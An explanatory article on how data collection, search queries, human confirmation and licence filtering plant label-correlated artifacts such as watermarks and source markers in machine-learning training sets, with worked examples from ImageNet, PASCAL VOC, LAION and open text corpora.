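# How Data Collection Pipelines Plant Label-Correlated Artifacts in Training Sets

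## What a label-correlated artifact is and how collection creates one

To build a classifier, a machine-learning model that sorts items into categories, developers gather a training set of photographs, scans, recordings or documents and label each item ("horse" or "no horse", "malignant" or "benign"). An algorithm then searches for whatever in the items predicts the labels. The items rarely come from one source. A dataset may draw on several hospitals, thousands of websites, or two older datasets that somebody merged. Each source leaves traces on the items it supplies, such as a watermark, a particular image size or a news site's page template.

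An artifact is a feature of a data item that comes from how someone collected or processed it, not from the thing it records. Most artifacts are harmless. A label-correlated artifact occurs more often with one label than with another, which is a problem because the algorithm can use the artifact, rather than the thing recorded, to get the answers right.

The research literature mostly calls these cases "spurious correlations", but its definitions do not agree. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious attribute as one that is non-predictive of the label. Another survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), argues instead that a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. This seems right. If all the malignant scans in a dataset came from one machine and all the benign scans from another, the machine's imprint would predict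 every diagnosis in that dataset, even though it came from the machine rather than the disease.

An artifact is a property of the data, whether or not anyone trains a model on it. A shortcut is an artifact, or some other incidental feature, that a trained model uses to predict the label. The same data can produce a shortcut in one model and none in another. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two models on photographs from the PASCAL VOC benchmark. One recognised horses mainly by a source tag in the corner, while the other relied on the horse and rider. Labels record only which answer is right, so nothing in the training task prevents a model from using the tag. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models tend to use a shortcut when it is simpler to learn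 or less noisy than the relevant features.

### Two sources and a marker

Suppose a developer pools two sources of 1,000 items each. In source A, 900 items are positive, and 80% of all items carry a marker, such as a logo. In source B, 100 items are positive, and 5% of all items carry the marker. Within each source, the marker is unrelated to the label, so it appears on 80% of A's positives and 80% of A's negatives.

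| | Positives | Marked positives | Negatives | Marked negatives | Share of marked items that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 900 | 720 | 100 | 80 | 90% |
| Source B | 100 | 5 | 900 | 45 | 10% |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 725 | 1,000 | 125 | 85% |

In the pool, 72.5% of positives carry the marker, but only 12.5% of negatives do. A classifier that calls every marked item positive and every unmarked item negative would get 725 positives and 875 negatives right, or 80% of the 2,000 items, without using any information about what the items show.

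Accuracy depends on the proportion of positives in a dataset, so researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead. AUC is the chance that a random positive item scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Here the positive is marked and the negative unmarked in 0.725 × 0.875, or 63.4%, of pairs. The two items tie in another 33.1% of pairs, which adds half that amount, or 16.6%. The marker alone therefore has an AUC of 0.80.

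A short formula shows where the 0.80 comes from. The gap between the marker's frequency among positives and its frequency among negatives is the product of two differences:

gap = (share of positives from A − share of negatives from A) × (marker rate in A − marker rate in B)

With the numbers above, the gap is (0.90 − 0.10) × (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.60, and the AUC of a yes-or-no feature is one half plus half the gap. The first factor is zero only if the two sources have the same proportion of positives, and the second only if they use the marker equally often, so when both differ, the pooled data must show a correlation. With three or more sources, the differences can in principle cancel out, though nothing in the collection process makes them do so.

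The marker only indicates an item's source, and 94% of marked items come from A. Within each source, marked and unmarked items are positive equally often (90% of the time in A and 10% in B), so the marker's AUC is 0.5.

Statisticians have known this mechanism for more than a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) treats it as a special case of that paradox, called Yule's Association Paradox, in which two variables are unrelated in every subgroup but related in the whole. For example, people who sleep in their clothes tend to wake up with headaches, but the association disappears when one compares people who drank the same amount. The web article *Simpson paradox* describes an early case from the statistician Karl Pearson's work with real measurements, in which skull length and breadth had correlations of 0.087 among men and −0.042 among women, but 0.197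 when he pooled the two. Drinking and sex play the same part in these examples as the data source does in a training set. According to the encyclopedia, the effect cannot occur if the grouping variable is unrelated to at least one of the other two variables. A collector could meet this condition by taking the same proportion of positives from every source, even if the logos stayed in the data.

The Chinese Mammography Database, a public collection of breast X-rays in two parts, comes close to the textbook form. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, counted 50.9% malignant cases among the 1,107 breasts in one part and 98.4% among the 765 in the other. Knowing only which part a breast belongs to predicts malignancy at an AUC of 0.7753, so any visible difference between the parts also predicts it to some degree. Four crude measures of image texture, including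 sharpness and contrast range, reached an AUC of 0.6275 on the pooled data and 0.5810 on the first part alone. A drop is expected because differences between the parts cannot help within one part, although each figure comes from a single run.

### Why an ordinary test set misses it

Developers check a model on a held-out test set, which comes from the same collection as the training data but is never used for training. This check works well against memorisation but is close to useless against artifacts, because a random split puts the artifact in both sets. If developers hold out 400 of the 2,000 items above, the test set will contain about 200 positives, 145 of them marked, and 200 negatives, 25 of them marked. The marker rule will score 80% again, and a larger test set would only make that estimate more precise.

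In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could classify these images by at least three rules: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. It did very well on new images drawn in the same way, but all three rules work on those images, so the result didn't show which one it had learned. When position no longer matched the category, the network did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

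An ordinary test can miss the artifact and even score the worse model higher. Suppose another rule examines the thing itself and is right 75% of the time in every source. On the held-out set, it scores 75% and the marker rule scores 80%. But in a new source C, where half the items are positive and the marker is again unrelated to the label, the marker rule is right only half the time, while the other rule is still right 75% of the time. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved a general version of this for the regression models they study, showing that spurious correlations can improve performance on data from the same distribution as the training set.

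The obvious remedy is to train on some sources and test on others, but the choice of metric still matters. On source B alone, the marker rule reaches 86% accuracy, higher than on the pool, because most of B's items are both unmarked and negative. Labeling every item negative would reach 90%. The rule's AUC of 0.5 shows that it separates positives from negatives no better than chance.

### When the label is a filter's decision

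General-purpose language models, and models that link images to text, first train on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of web text or captioned pictures. Nobody labels these items, but developers filter what they scrape before training on it. For example, they use quality classifiers to score web pages and keep the best. Every filter sorts items into two classes, kept and dropped, and these classes act as labels that an artifact can correlate with.

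The same arithmetic applies to filtering if A and B are two groups of websites, the marker is a formatting habit common in A, and "positive" means "kept". Before filtering, 850 of the 2,000 pages have the habit, or 42.5%. Afterwards, 725 of the 1,000 remaining pages have it, or 72.5%. The filter can cause this shift without using the formatting at all, as long as it favours A's pages for some other reason.

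A model trained on the pages that pass the filter has no label to guess, so it learns a distorted picture of how common the habit is. Detecting the distortion requires comparing those pages with the dropped ones, so it matters whether the developers stored them. A filter that is itself a trained classifier can also learn a shortcut. If the texts its developers taught it to treat as good have a distinctive layout, layout is a label-correlated artifact in the filter's training data, and the filter may score pages higher for that layout itself.

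### Neighbouring problems

Label-correlated artifacts are a different defect from wrong labels. Every label in the two-source example is correct, so having experts relabel all 2,000 items would not change the marker's AUC.

Label-correlated artifacts more closely resemble deliberate poisoning. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a few training items that carry a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, and gives them a chosen label, so that the trained model assigns that label to anything with the patch. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes backdoors and shortcuts as the same statistical object, a correlation introduced by distorted sampling, and suggests that methods for finding backdoors may also find shortcuts. An attacker picks the trigger and wants it to stay hidden, whereas an artifact is an unintended by-product of ordinary work, and anyone who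 knows how the collectors worked has a fair chance of guessing what to look for.

Overlap between training and test items also inflates scores, because the model is tested on something it has already seen. Careless pooling can cause this too. CBIS-DDSM, another mammography collection, has separate sets of cases for calcifications and masses, each with its own official split. Toufah and colleagues found that combining the two sets while keeping the official splits puts 31 patients in both the training and test data. Removing those patients fixes the overlap but not an artifact, which can inflate scores even when no patient is repeated.

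### Real associations, and the disputed edge

Some features predict a label for reasons unrelated to the pipeline. In the Chinese mammography data, age alone predicts malignancy at an AUC of 0.6832. Toufah and colleagues would halt a study if image size or texture reached 0.60, but they exempt age because its link with cancer can be a property of the patient population. The standard example from photography is the link between cows and grass, which exists because cows graze in meadows, not because of how images are scraped. Geirhos and colleagues note that many models fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

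*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes world-induced correlations, such as the water behind waterbirds, from sampling-induced ones, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds. A good way to tell them apart is to ask whether the correlation would remain if someone collected the data again by another route. The water would still be there but the signature would not, so only the signature is an artifact, though a model can use either as a shortcut.

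Researchers disagree about how much the distinction matters. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers to find out why researchers call a correlation spurious. The reason was that it fails to generalise to new data in 126 papers, that it is irrelevant to the task in 104, that it does harm in 80, and that a human would not use it in 53 (a paper could count more than once). Only 12 relied on causality, which is how statistics defines the term. By most of these standards, grass behind a cow and a logo on a horse picture are equally bad. Medical work often groups the two kinds together. For example, *ShortKit-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical images, lists acquisition artifacts, scanner identity and demographic proxies side by side.

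Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, object to this grouping. They argue that background is evidence, and sometimes the only good evidence when the object is small or half hidden. They cite an earlier experiment in which a classifier that saw only backgrounds correctly identified nearly 75% of the images that an object-only classifier got wrong. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) reports measurements that support both views. The researchers cut objects out of photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, and pasted them onto other backgrounds. All 35 models they tested did worse as the background became less related to the object, losing roughly 9 to 19 percentage points between the most and the least similar pairings. But removing the natural background also lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points. With the object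 painted out, six representative models still named the right category 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. So context helps when images resemble the training set and hurts when they don't, and removing it discards useful evidence in a way that removing a logo does not.

The hardest cases are features whose correlation with the label is partly real and partly created by collection. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained models to find effusion, a build-up of fluid, in chest X-rays. Patients with effusion in their data were on average 3.1 years older than patients without it. The researchers then discarded some older patients without effusion and some younger patients with it, until the difference reached 11.2 years. Average AUC, the usual measure of performance, rose from 0.882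 to 0.901, but performance became far more uneven across ages. Some of the original 3.1-year difference may have a medical cause, but the increase came from discarding patients, and no single X-ray shows which part of the correlation it belongs to. Brown and colleagues therefore count the use of age as a shortcut only where it makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance, and they let the user decide how much improvement is considerable.

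## Choosing search queries and licences

After choosing labels, developers decide where to look for items and which items they may legally use. They make both decisions before seeing any data, and these decisions largely determine which source supplies which label. In the two-source example, the marker predicted the label because the sources had different proportions of positives. Searching for images by class name makes that difference about as large as possible.

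### Class names as search terms

ImageNet is a well-documented case. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, describe how they built the original collection, from which the organisers of a recognition contest later drew the 1,000-category benchmark. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, each with a short definition. It has around 80,000 such sets for nouns, and the researchers wanted an average of 500 to 1,000 clean images for most of them. For each category they followed the same steps:

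1. They sent the category's synonyms to several image search engines.
2. The engines returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, so the researchers made more queries by adding a word from a parent category if that word also appeared in the definition. WordNet defines a whippet as a small, slender dog of greyhound type, so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound".
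3. They translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch, Italian and other languages, using WordNets in those languages.
4. They removed duplicates, which left more than 10,000 candidates per category on average. They needed that many because only about 10% of image search results were accurate.
5. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look at the candidates alongside the definition and mark those that showed the object.

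We can treat each category's search results as a source. Every whippet picture comes from the whippet searches, and hardly any picture of another category does. The first factor in the formula from the previous section is therefore close to 1, its maximum, so any difference between the whippet results and the other results carries over to the dataset almost in full. If a kennel club's logo appeared on 12% of whippet results and 1% of the others, the gap would be 0.11, and the logo alone would have an AUC of 0.555.

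A search engine returns pictures from the sites that rank well for a word. For a dog breed these may be the sites of breeders and dog shows, and for a household product they may be shops, each with its own lighting, framing and logos. The watermark on ImageNet's carton pictures, which the next section covers, is a known example. The extra queries can widen the differences between categories. A category's queries include a parent term only if its definition contains one, and a Chinese translation only if the Chinese WordNet has an entry for it, so the pictures for some categories probably come from more countries than those for others.

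Testing on the benchmark's own images doesn't reveal these artifacts. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers took the training images from ImageNet, then gathered more images with the same strategy and split them at random into validation and test sets. A site that dominated the search results for a word could therefore supply both training and test images.

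A picture's country of origin is easier to measure than its photographic style. *No Classification without Representation* (2017) used web addresses and surrounding text to work out where ImageNet's pictures came from. Of the pictures that could be placed, 1% came from China and 2.1% from India. This skew is not in itself correlated with the labels.

Location can become correlated with a label when one category's pictures come from a particular country more often than other categories' pictures do. *Bugs in the Data* (2022), a review of ImageNet's wildlife categories, reports that 62% of the pictures labelled "jay" show the blue jay, a US species. Blue plumage is a feature of the bird, so it isn't strictly an artifact, but how often it appears in "jay" pictures depends on where the pictures came from. When ImageNet's pictures show a different bird from the one on the label, that bird also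 tends to be from the United States.

### Confirming candidates by eye

The workers' votes filtered the images further, and the number of votes required depended on the category. Deng and colleagues found that people agreed easily about cats but not about Burmese cats. Two votes in favour and none against gave 97% confidence that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat. So they had at least 10 workers vote on each image in a sample from every category, calculated the confidence given by each pattern of votes, and collected votes on each remaining image until the confidence reached a set threshold.

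By this standard, an independent check of 80 categories found 99.7% of images correct on average. But the workers answered only a yes-or-no question and, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out, did not see similar categories as alternatives.

A filter like this can create a correlation even when every label is right. Suppose half the candidates for some breed show the dog against a plain background, and workers confirm 95% of those but only 60% of the cluttered ones. The share with plain backgrounds rises from 50% to 61%. In an easier category, where workers confirm 95% of both, it stays at 50%, so a plain background is now correlated with the breed label. Deng and colleagues encouraged workers to accept pictures with clutter or partly hidden objects, which may have weakened the effect.

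Shirali and Hardt (2024), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, investigated how much looking at the pictures had mattered in building ImageNet. They built a second version from LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images from web pages, and chose the images by caption alone. A caption had to contain one of a category's synonyms and resemble the category's name and definition. The second condition was necessary because some synonyms have other meanings. "Puma", for instance, is a synonym for cougar in WordNet but usually refers to a brand on the web. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

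They explain the expected difference with a causal diagram. A category Y gives rise to an image X and a caption T. In LAIONet, an arrow runs from the caption to the selection decision S, but none runs from the image. For images with the same caption, selection therefore reveals nothing more about the image:

p(X | T = t, S = 1) = p(X | T = t)

A caption usually holds much less information than a picture, so selecting pictures by caption should preserve most of their variety. The diagram for ImageNet has an additional arrow from the image to the selection decision because workers looked at each picture before accepting it, and the search engines may also have used visual features. With that arrow, the equation need not hold, and the selected images can differ considerably from a typical picture of the category.

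Shirali and Hardt measured variety with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a caption match. CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, and they compared these lists for images in the same category. LAIONet's images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost two-thirds of the categories. Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet, and they did poorly in the categories where LAIONet was more varied. When CLIP itself was used as a classifier, its accuracy differed by only 2% between the two datasets. This suggests that LAIONet's images aren't harder to recognise in general, although CLIP may have an advantage on images chosen with its own text scores.

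Three further tests support the idea that the images themselves affected selection:

- ImageNetV2, a later recreation of the benchmark's test set, comes in three versions. On average, 73%, 85% and 93% of workers accepted each image in them. The 73% version had about as much variety as LAIONet, and the versions with higher acceptance rates were more like the original ImageNet.
- Other researchers had recovered the Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for about a third of ImageNet's training images. Most matched their category well, but many did not, and on average at least 5% of the other categories were a better match for those. The caption alone is unlikely to have put such images in their category.
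- For each recovered caption, Shirali and Hardt found the closest caption in LAION and took its image. If captions had decided everything, these images should have been as similar to one another as ImageNet's, but they were significantly more varied in almost 70% of categories.

The ImageNetV2 result is the most convincing, because the versions differ mainly in how strictly people confirmed the images. The other two tests depend on the recovered captions containing all the text available when ImageNet's creators collected the images, and Shirali and Hardt acknowledge that they may not. LAIONet's images were also not selected by caption alone, because LAION's creators had already discarded pairs with a CLIP score below 0.3, and that score depends on the image. The causal diagram omits this step.

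More variety does not necessarily mean fewer artifacts, either. The diagram omits the website an image came from. If a shop writes all its captions to one pattern and puts its logo on every picture, selecting images by caption also selects for the logo. Shirali and Hardt recommend selecting on a short text description when variety matters. That seems sound, but it reduces only the distortion from selecting images by their content and doesn't correct for which sites use the category's name.

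### Collecting images before naming classes

A collector can also gather the images first and label them afterwards. For *The Open Images Dataset V4*, Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018) started with every Flickr image that had a CC BY licence in November 2015. This licence lets anyone reuse a work if they credit its author. They used no list of class names or tags to choose images, and discarded those that appeared elsewhere on the web, partly to avoid the simple pictures that image search engines tend to return. About 9 million images remained, many of them showing complex scenes.

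No image entered this collection because of its label, so the first factor in the formula is no longer close to 1 by construction. But Kuznetsova and colleagues used classifiers to propose the labels, which people then confirmed or rejected. The classifiers were trained on JFT, an internal Google dataset from which the researchers also chose the 19,794 classes. For the validation and test images, people checked only labels that a classifier had scored above 0.5. If that classifier had learned to recognise a class partly by a logo, pictures with the logo would have been more likely to receive the label. This risk is smaller for the training images, because the researchers used dozens of classifiers and sampled low scores as well as high ones.

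Open Images was collected without using class names, but it was still unrepresentative of the world. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021), citing the earlier geographical study, reports that over 32% of Open Images came from the United States and over 60% from six countries in North America and Europe, while China and India together supplied 3%. The earlier study determined locations for only about 2 million of the 9 million images. Flickr users also specialise, so someone who uploads thousands of bird photographs with a signature in the corner could still make that signature correlate with birds.

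### How collectors detect a licence

Collection for Open Images began with a choice of licence, as it does for several recent text datasets. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) accepts text in the public domain, which copyright no longer protects or never did, and text whose owner lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. Of the standard Creative Commons licences, it accepts CC BY, CC BY-SA (which requires adaptations to carry the same licence) and CC0 (which gives up the author's rights), but not those that forbid commercial use or adaptation.

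On the open web, collectors have to find the licence in a page's code. Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for text patterns that indicate an accepted Creative Commons licence. A match doesn't show what the licence covers. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article that isn't openly licensed but includes somebody else's CC BY photograph, and says that no automated method can tell which item on a site a licence applies to. Kandpal and colleagues therefore checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand and kept only the 537 where the licence applied to all the text.

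The search also misses some openly licensed pages. Many sites display the licence as an image badge, and Kandpal and colleagues found that automatic tools often overlook these badges. The filter can therefore treat two sites with the same licence differently because of their page design, which makes the design a label-correlated artifact.

van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, a collection built to train a language model for Dutch and English, use a more detailed method. Their software parses each page and records whether a licence appears in the head (the part of the code that holds a page's metadata), the body or the footer, whether it is a metadata tag or an ordinary link, and whether the page contains conflicting licences. A metadata tag in the head gets more weight than a link in the body, which might apply to a single image. Footers can mislead as well,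 since some of them credit only the icons on the site.

To remove such errors, the team worked with whole domains. They first removed domains without a CC0, CC BY or public domain mark, then kept only pages with the licence in the header or footer. Finally, they manually checked every remaining domain with more than 250,000 words and discarded anything they had not verified. This left about 40 million Dutch tokens (words or pieces of words) out of 2.76 billion. Not all of the removed text had a doubtful licence, because the larger set contains duplicates and pages under CC BY-SA, which this project does not accept. The manual check also favours big websites, because smaller ones were discarded without review even if their licence was valid.

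For text from libraries and archives, collectors can usually find the licence in the dataset's metadata, but the metadata can be wrong. Kandpal and colleagues describe "license laundering", in which someone who doesn't own a work reposts it under an open licence. They therefore excluded YouTube-Commons, a collection of video transcripts, and OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers. They chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand instead.

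Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) used the same definition of an open licence in *The German Commons*, but they trusted the licences given by established providers without auditing them independently. They included both collections that the other team excluded, and YouTube-Commons supplies 14.48 billion of the 19.89 billion tokens in their web category. The two teams agreed on the definition but used different sources because they verified licences differently.

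### What a licence rule selects

In the German Commons, a collection of German text from 41 sources, licences closely follow the type of text. The table gives figures from Gienapp and colleagues, and average lengths calculated from them. "Copyleft" covers CC BY-SA and similar licences, and "cultural" text is mostly books.

| Licence group | Documents | Tokens | Share of tokens | Average tokens per document | Main types of text, by tokens |
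|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public domain | 13.95 million | 126.61 billion | 74.9% | about 9,080 | News 57%, cultural 39% |
| Attribution | 12.97 million | 34.48 billion | 20.4% | about 2,660 | Web 89%, cultural 10% |
| Copyleft | 11.87 million | 7.93 billion | 4.7% | about 670 | Web 52%, political 34% |

These figures add up to about 169 billion tokens, but Gienapp and colleagues give the size of the corpus as 154.56 billion, so the shares are more useful than the totals. News and cultural text make up 97% of the public domain tokens and 10% of the others. By the formula for a yes-or-no feature, a classifier that used only whether a token came from one of these two categories would separate public domain text from the rest with an AUC of about 0.93.

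The differences in length come largely from particular sources. Wikipedia discussions make up 8.35 million documents, about 70% of the copyleft group, and average about 146 tokens each. The Berlin State Library's collection also has short documents because it treats each page of a book as a separate document, while other collections keep whole books together. Developers who train on long documents separately would therefore get a very different mix, because cultural text supplies 84% of the tokens in documents of more than 32,768 tokens but only 26% in those of up to 2,048.

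Copyright expires with age, so selecting public domain text tends to favour older text. One newspaper archive in the German Commons corpus covers 1671 to 1994, and much of the cultural text dates from the 18th to the 20th century. Gienapp and colleagues report that news and cultural text together make up 82% of the corpus, and warn of a bias towards the past. Much of this text also comes from scanned pages, so it contains recognition errors as well as old spelling and subjects.

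Poor copyright records can strengthen the effect. In the United States, books published before 1929 are in the public domain, which makes them easy to identify. The New York Public Library estimates that around 480,000 books from 1929 to 1989 are also in the public domain because nobody renewed their copyright, but according to Baack and colleagues, no one has yet identified the specific titles. A cautious collector will leave them out, so the dataset may contain less text from after 1928, regardless of how much people wrote.

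Openly licensed text is not always old, however. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, although their analysis omits a large court archive and the early 20th-century books. Code makes up most of the dataset's raw size, and the dataset also contains millions of recent research papers. How selecting openly licensed text affects the dates in a dataset depends on what people in a given language and field have released under open licences.

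Small differences between licence rules can matter as much as the general preference for open text. Van Oort and colleagues reject text under CC BY-SA, including Wikipedia, because they assume that a model trained on it might have to carry the same licence. Instead, they took facts from Wikidata, a CC0 database, turned them into Dutch sentences with scripts, and had a language model rewrite the results. They concede that the rewritten text is less repetitive but still below human quality. It contains many of the same facts as Wikipedia, but in much more uniform prose. KL3M, another collection that excludes CC BY-SA text, consists almost entirely of government documents, according to Kandpal and colleagues.

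These shifts in content appear to affect what models learn. Kandpal and colleagues trained models of the same size and design on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The model trained on filtered, openly licensed text from their Common Pile did best on two tests of scientific and academic knowledge, but significantly worse on three tests of everyday reasoning than models trained on collections with fewer licence restrictions. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports, which are scarce in the Common Pile, help with at least one of the three reasoning tests. The collections also differ in their filtering and in how often they repeat text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the licence rule.

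A model or quality filter could also use a more direct shortcut by responding to the wording of the licence notice itself. Kandpal and colleagues removed licence statements and other repetitive text from some of their sources before training, which would limit this but leave the differences in topic, date and length. Their paper and those on the German Commons and the GPT-NL corpus do not test whether a model or filter uses the notice as a cue. Although the correlation between licences and other features of the text is well documented, there is little documentation of models using it. A simple test would be to compare scores for the same pages with and without the notice.

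## Watermarks, logos and written text in scraped images

Photographers, picture agencies and shops often print a name over the images they publish, and a scraper copies the name along with the image. The mark then works like the logo in the two-source example. PASCAL VOC and ImageNet, two of the best-known computer vision benchmarks, contain such marks.

### The copyright mark on PASCAL VOC's horses

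A copyright mark on some of the horse pictures in the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC went unnoticed for years, even though the dataset has only 9,963 photographs in 20 categories and one person could look at all of them in a few days. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the mark on about 20% of the horse images, at the bottom or bottom left, after heatmaps of the pixels behind a classifier's decisions highlighted that area.

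If a mark appears on 20% of horse pictures and almost no others, using it alone to detect horses gives an AUC of only about 0.60, because it can't distinguish the other 80% of horse pictures from pictures of other things. But a marked picture almost always shows a horse, so a classifier can use the mark where it appears and other clues where it doesn't.

The model that relied on the mark was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design without a deep network. It describes small patches of a greyscale image by their edges and summarises the patches as a list of numbers. It does this for the whole image and separately for three strips and four quarters, then adds up all the numbers using weights fixed during training. Because the bottom-left quarter has its own numbers, training can give a large weight to anything that keeps appearing there.

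Lapuschkin and colleagues edited some images to check whether the mark mattered. When they erased the mark from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". They showed this on individual examples and did not count how often it happened across the dataset, so we don't know how many of the classifier's correct answers depended on the mark.

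The researchers compared the Fisher vector classifier with a deep network, whose answer and heatmap stayed virtually the same when the mark was removed. The two models had nearly equal benchmark scores on horses. The Fisher vector classifier's average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures that show a category above those that don't, was 80.45%, and the deep network's was 81.60%. Across all 20 categories, the averages were 59.99% for the Fisher vector classifier and 72.12% for the deep network.

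The older model's next-best score for an animal was 59.92%, for cats, and its score for cows was only 47.60%. A classifier that does so much better on horses than on cows is probably using something other than the animal. The mark may not explain the whole difference, because many of the unmarked horse pictures came from show-jumping events and the classifier also used the hurdles.

The deep network had an advantage because it had learned from ImageNet, which includes zebras and sorrel horses, before training on PASCAL VOC. But it also relied on an artifact to recognize aeroplanes. The researchers had made every image square by repeating its border pixels, which produced bands of plain blue around many aeroplanes. The network used these bands as evidence of an aeroplane, and padding the images differently strongly affected its output.

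### Chinese watermarks on ImageNet's cartons

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar mark in ImageNet. Many training images in the "carton" category have Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the validation images of cartons has such a mark.

PASCAL VOC's horse marks also appeared in the test images, so they raised the classifier's score. The carton watermark is absent from the validation images, so a model that has learned to rely on it can't use it there. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, recognised 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% of images overall. The low score may have been a sign of this reliance, but a category that is simply difficult would also score low.

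To measure the effect, Li and colleagues built a test set called ImageNet-W. They printed the Chinese word for "shortcut", repeated three times, in semi-transparent white across the middle of every ImageNet validation image. If accuracy on cartons rises, the model is treating the text as evidence of a carton, because text that only covers part of an object should make every category harder to recognise.

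| Model | Training data | Accuracy without watermark | Change with watermark (points) | Change on cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| ViT-H/14 (MAE) | ImageNet | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 72.7% | −4.9 | +12 |
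| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 |

ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the models in the main comparison lost 10.7 points on average. The ViT models, which use the newer transformer design, lost much less overall. But those trained only on ImageNet still gained 30 points or more on cartons, so their smaller loss does not mean they ignored the watermark.

The 26.7-point loss is also close to a worst case. Li and colleagues chose the Chinese word for "shortcut" because it had the largest effect and looked most like the marks in the training images. The six other texts they tried on ResNet-50 caused losses of 2.7 to 12.3 points. Every text raised carton accuracy, by 18 to 34 points for other Chinese, Japanese and Korean text and by 4 to 8 points for English and Arabic. We would expect this pattern if the network had learned the look of dense East Asian characters rather than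 particular words.

Only part of the loss comes from images that the network mistakes for cartons. The probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by an average of 7.56 points across all the images, while accuracy fell by 26.7 points. The text also hides part of the object and may lead the network to choose other wrong categories for some images.

The CLIP models did not train on ImageNet's labels. They chose whichever category name best matched the image, so their gains on cartons must come from somewhere else. Li and colleagues found watermarked carton pictures in the LAION collections, which some of the CLIP models trained on. That is a plausible explanation, because the same factories' pictures could easily end up in both ImageNet and LAION.

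The evidence is weaker for CLIP than for the ImageNet models. ImageNet has 50 validation images per category, so a gain of 12 to 16 points is only six to eight images. Li and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNetV2, which has only ten carton images, and two of the CLIP models gained no accuracy, although they gave "carton" a higher probability. The paper shows examples of marked cartons in LAION but gives no count. The watermark raised CLIP's probability for "carton" by at most 0.03 points when averaged over all categories. It seems to help CLIP when an image already looks like a carton and to do little otherwise.

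### Other ImageNet categories

Chinese suppliers probably use watermarked pictures to advertise other products besides cartons. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, looked for other affected categories in 20 networks trained on ImageNet. They took 998 ImageNet pictures and made four marked copies of each, one each with seven random Chinese, Latin or Hindi characters and one with seven digits, all placed at a random position. For each of the 1,000 categories, they then calculated an AUC to measure how well the network's score for that category separated the marked pictures from the originals.

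Like the score for "carton", the scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" rose with Chinese characters, although none of these objects usually has writing on it. The AUCs for Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits were much lower, and the highest of them belonged to categories where text is normal, such as "web site" and "book jacket". That contrast is the best evidence that the Chinese marks are a collection artifact, since writing is a real feature of book jackets but not of brooms.

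In the GoogLeNet network, 285 of the 1,000 category scores were sensitive to Chinese marks. That count includes scores that reliably fall when a mark appears as well as scores that rise, and a changed score does not always change the network's final answer. Bykov and colleagues did not count the watermarks in each category's training pictures, so their results show which outputs the marks affect but not how those associations arose. For instance, a network that has learned to detect Chinese characters to help it recognize cartons might reuse that detector in other categories.

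### How common watermarks are in web data

Chinese watermarks are probably rare in ImageNet as a whole. Bykov and colleagues sampled one image per category and had to remove only two that already had them. Watermarks in general are much more common in newer web collections.

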